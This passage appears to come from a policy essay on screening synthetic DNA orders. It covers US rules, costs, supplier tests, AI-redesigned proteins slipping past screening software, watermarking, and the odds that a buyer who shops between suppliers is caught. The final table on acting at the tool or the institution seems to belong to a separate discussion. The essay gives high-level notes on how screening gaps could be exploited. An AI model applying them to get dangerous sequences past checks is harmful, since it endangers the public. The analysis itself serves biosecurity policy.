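*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but ask for proof of legitimate use only when an order contains a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent. A wrong flag then means paperwork and delay for an honest scientist. Wrong flags may be common, since Khan and Thorat cite a test in which 34 per cent of the results from a standard similarity search wrongly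 pointed to a pathogen or toxin, though that share of search results does not show how many customers a supplier would wrongly question.

The cost of checking each order is small but not trivial. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 to check the legitimacy of a gene-length order, and identifies cost as a major barrier to wider screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports complaints from companies that following up flags needs expert staff, and that screening takes up a growing share of the cost as the price of DNA falls.

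#### The current rules

American screening was voluntary for about two decades. In 2024 the government announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened, but the next administration withdrew the policy in May 2025. Its replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarises the requirements:

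- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years.

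The rules take full effect in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the 2024 policy relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves (CITI Program, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). 王 (2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*) reports doubts that NIST will get the money for this testing, and a warning that universities' biosafety officers face a heavy workload.

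Privately funded buyers are exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier. Large American synthesis companies support such a law, and have an interest in it because their rivals would also have to pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules can favour large firms, which find compliance easier.

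Britain has voluntary guidance. A proposed EU law would require every supplier selling in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect it to be adopted before 2027. They estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases. A rule covering the whole US market could affect perhaps half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

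#### How well suppliers' screening works

In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to provide disguised orders from which a laboratory could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's screening association, called the test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* instead describes the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the consortium is right, the test is weaker evidence of how suppliers would treat a stranger's order, but it still shows that a respectable affiliation can get an order past the sequence check.

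In 2025, researchers tested screening software on protein sequences that AI had redesigned. Every redesigned protein escaped at least one system. The researchers then helped develop an update that flagged 97 per cent, though *Compounding asymmetries* reports that performance still varied between tools in later tests.

A miss rate of 3 per cent would be excellent for student essays but is worrying when one success could start an epidemic. If an AI developer's safeguards let through 10 per cent of dangerous requests and a supplier missed 3 per cent of the resulting orders, 0.3 per cent of the requests would get past both, provided the failures were independent. They may not be, because someone who has persuaded a model to redesign a sequence may be more likely to get past the supplier as a result.

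Google DeepMind is trying to make the design tool help suppliers with their own checks. Its prototype SynthID Bio, described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, watermarks AI-designed proteins without degrading their function, so that a supplier could recognise them. Most such designs will be legitimate, so a watermark would justify a closer look but not a refusal. As with text, a missing watermark would be only weak evidence that a protein was not designed with AI.

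#### Shopping for a supplier

Displacement here means that a malicious buyer tries one supplier after another until one does not screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 that address this. The goals are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Published information should also leave such a buyer unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

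If 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and 90 per cent of those catch a dangerous one, a supplier chosen at random has a 72 per cent chance of catching it. A refused buyer can try another supplier, but if suppliers also report the orders they refuse, each attempt adds to the risk of exposure. A buyer who tried three suppliers at random would then be reported at least once about 98 per cent of the time. Reporting therefore keeps buyers from defeating the check by switching suppliers, provided that the authorities investigate the reports.

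Experts disagree about how much misuse these measures prevent. Epstein and colleagues report that some consider screening requirements largely performative, because research institutions already supervise their scientists, while others fear an AI-assisted pandemic. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, supports screening but notes that people can obtain dangerous pathogens in other ways. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

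### Conditions that favour each point

| Condition | Favours the tool | Favours the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Visible intent | The request reveals the purpose, as in undressing a real person | The purpose appears only when someone uses the output, as with phishing |
| Point at which the harm is complete | When the tool creates the output | When somebody believes, pays for or publishes it |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the harm | A hold, correction or refund can limit it |
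| Number of institutions | Many small recipients, each with little expertise | A few large ones that handle most cases |
| Concentration of tools | A few hosted services | Many services, or open-weight models |
| Cost of errors | Refused users lose little | Refusals would cost many honest users, while a check costs each a short delay |
| Ability to appeal | The host can verify a user's purpose and restore access | The institution can hear the person and correct its decision |

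The conditions often conflict. A cloned voice sounds the same whether it is used for fraud or an audiobook, and many services can make one, which favours acting at the institution. But the first recipients are millions of families, who have little expertise and only minutes to decide, which favours acting at the tool. Banks are a useful place to act because there are few of them and nearly every transfer passes through one.
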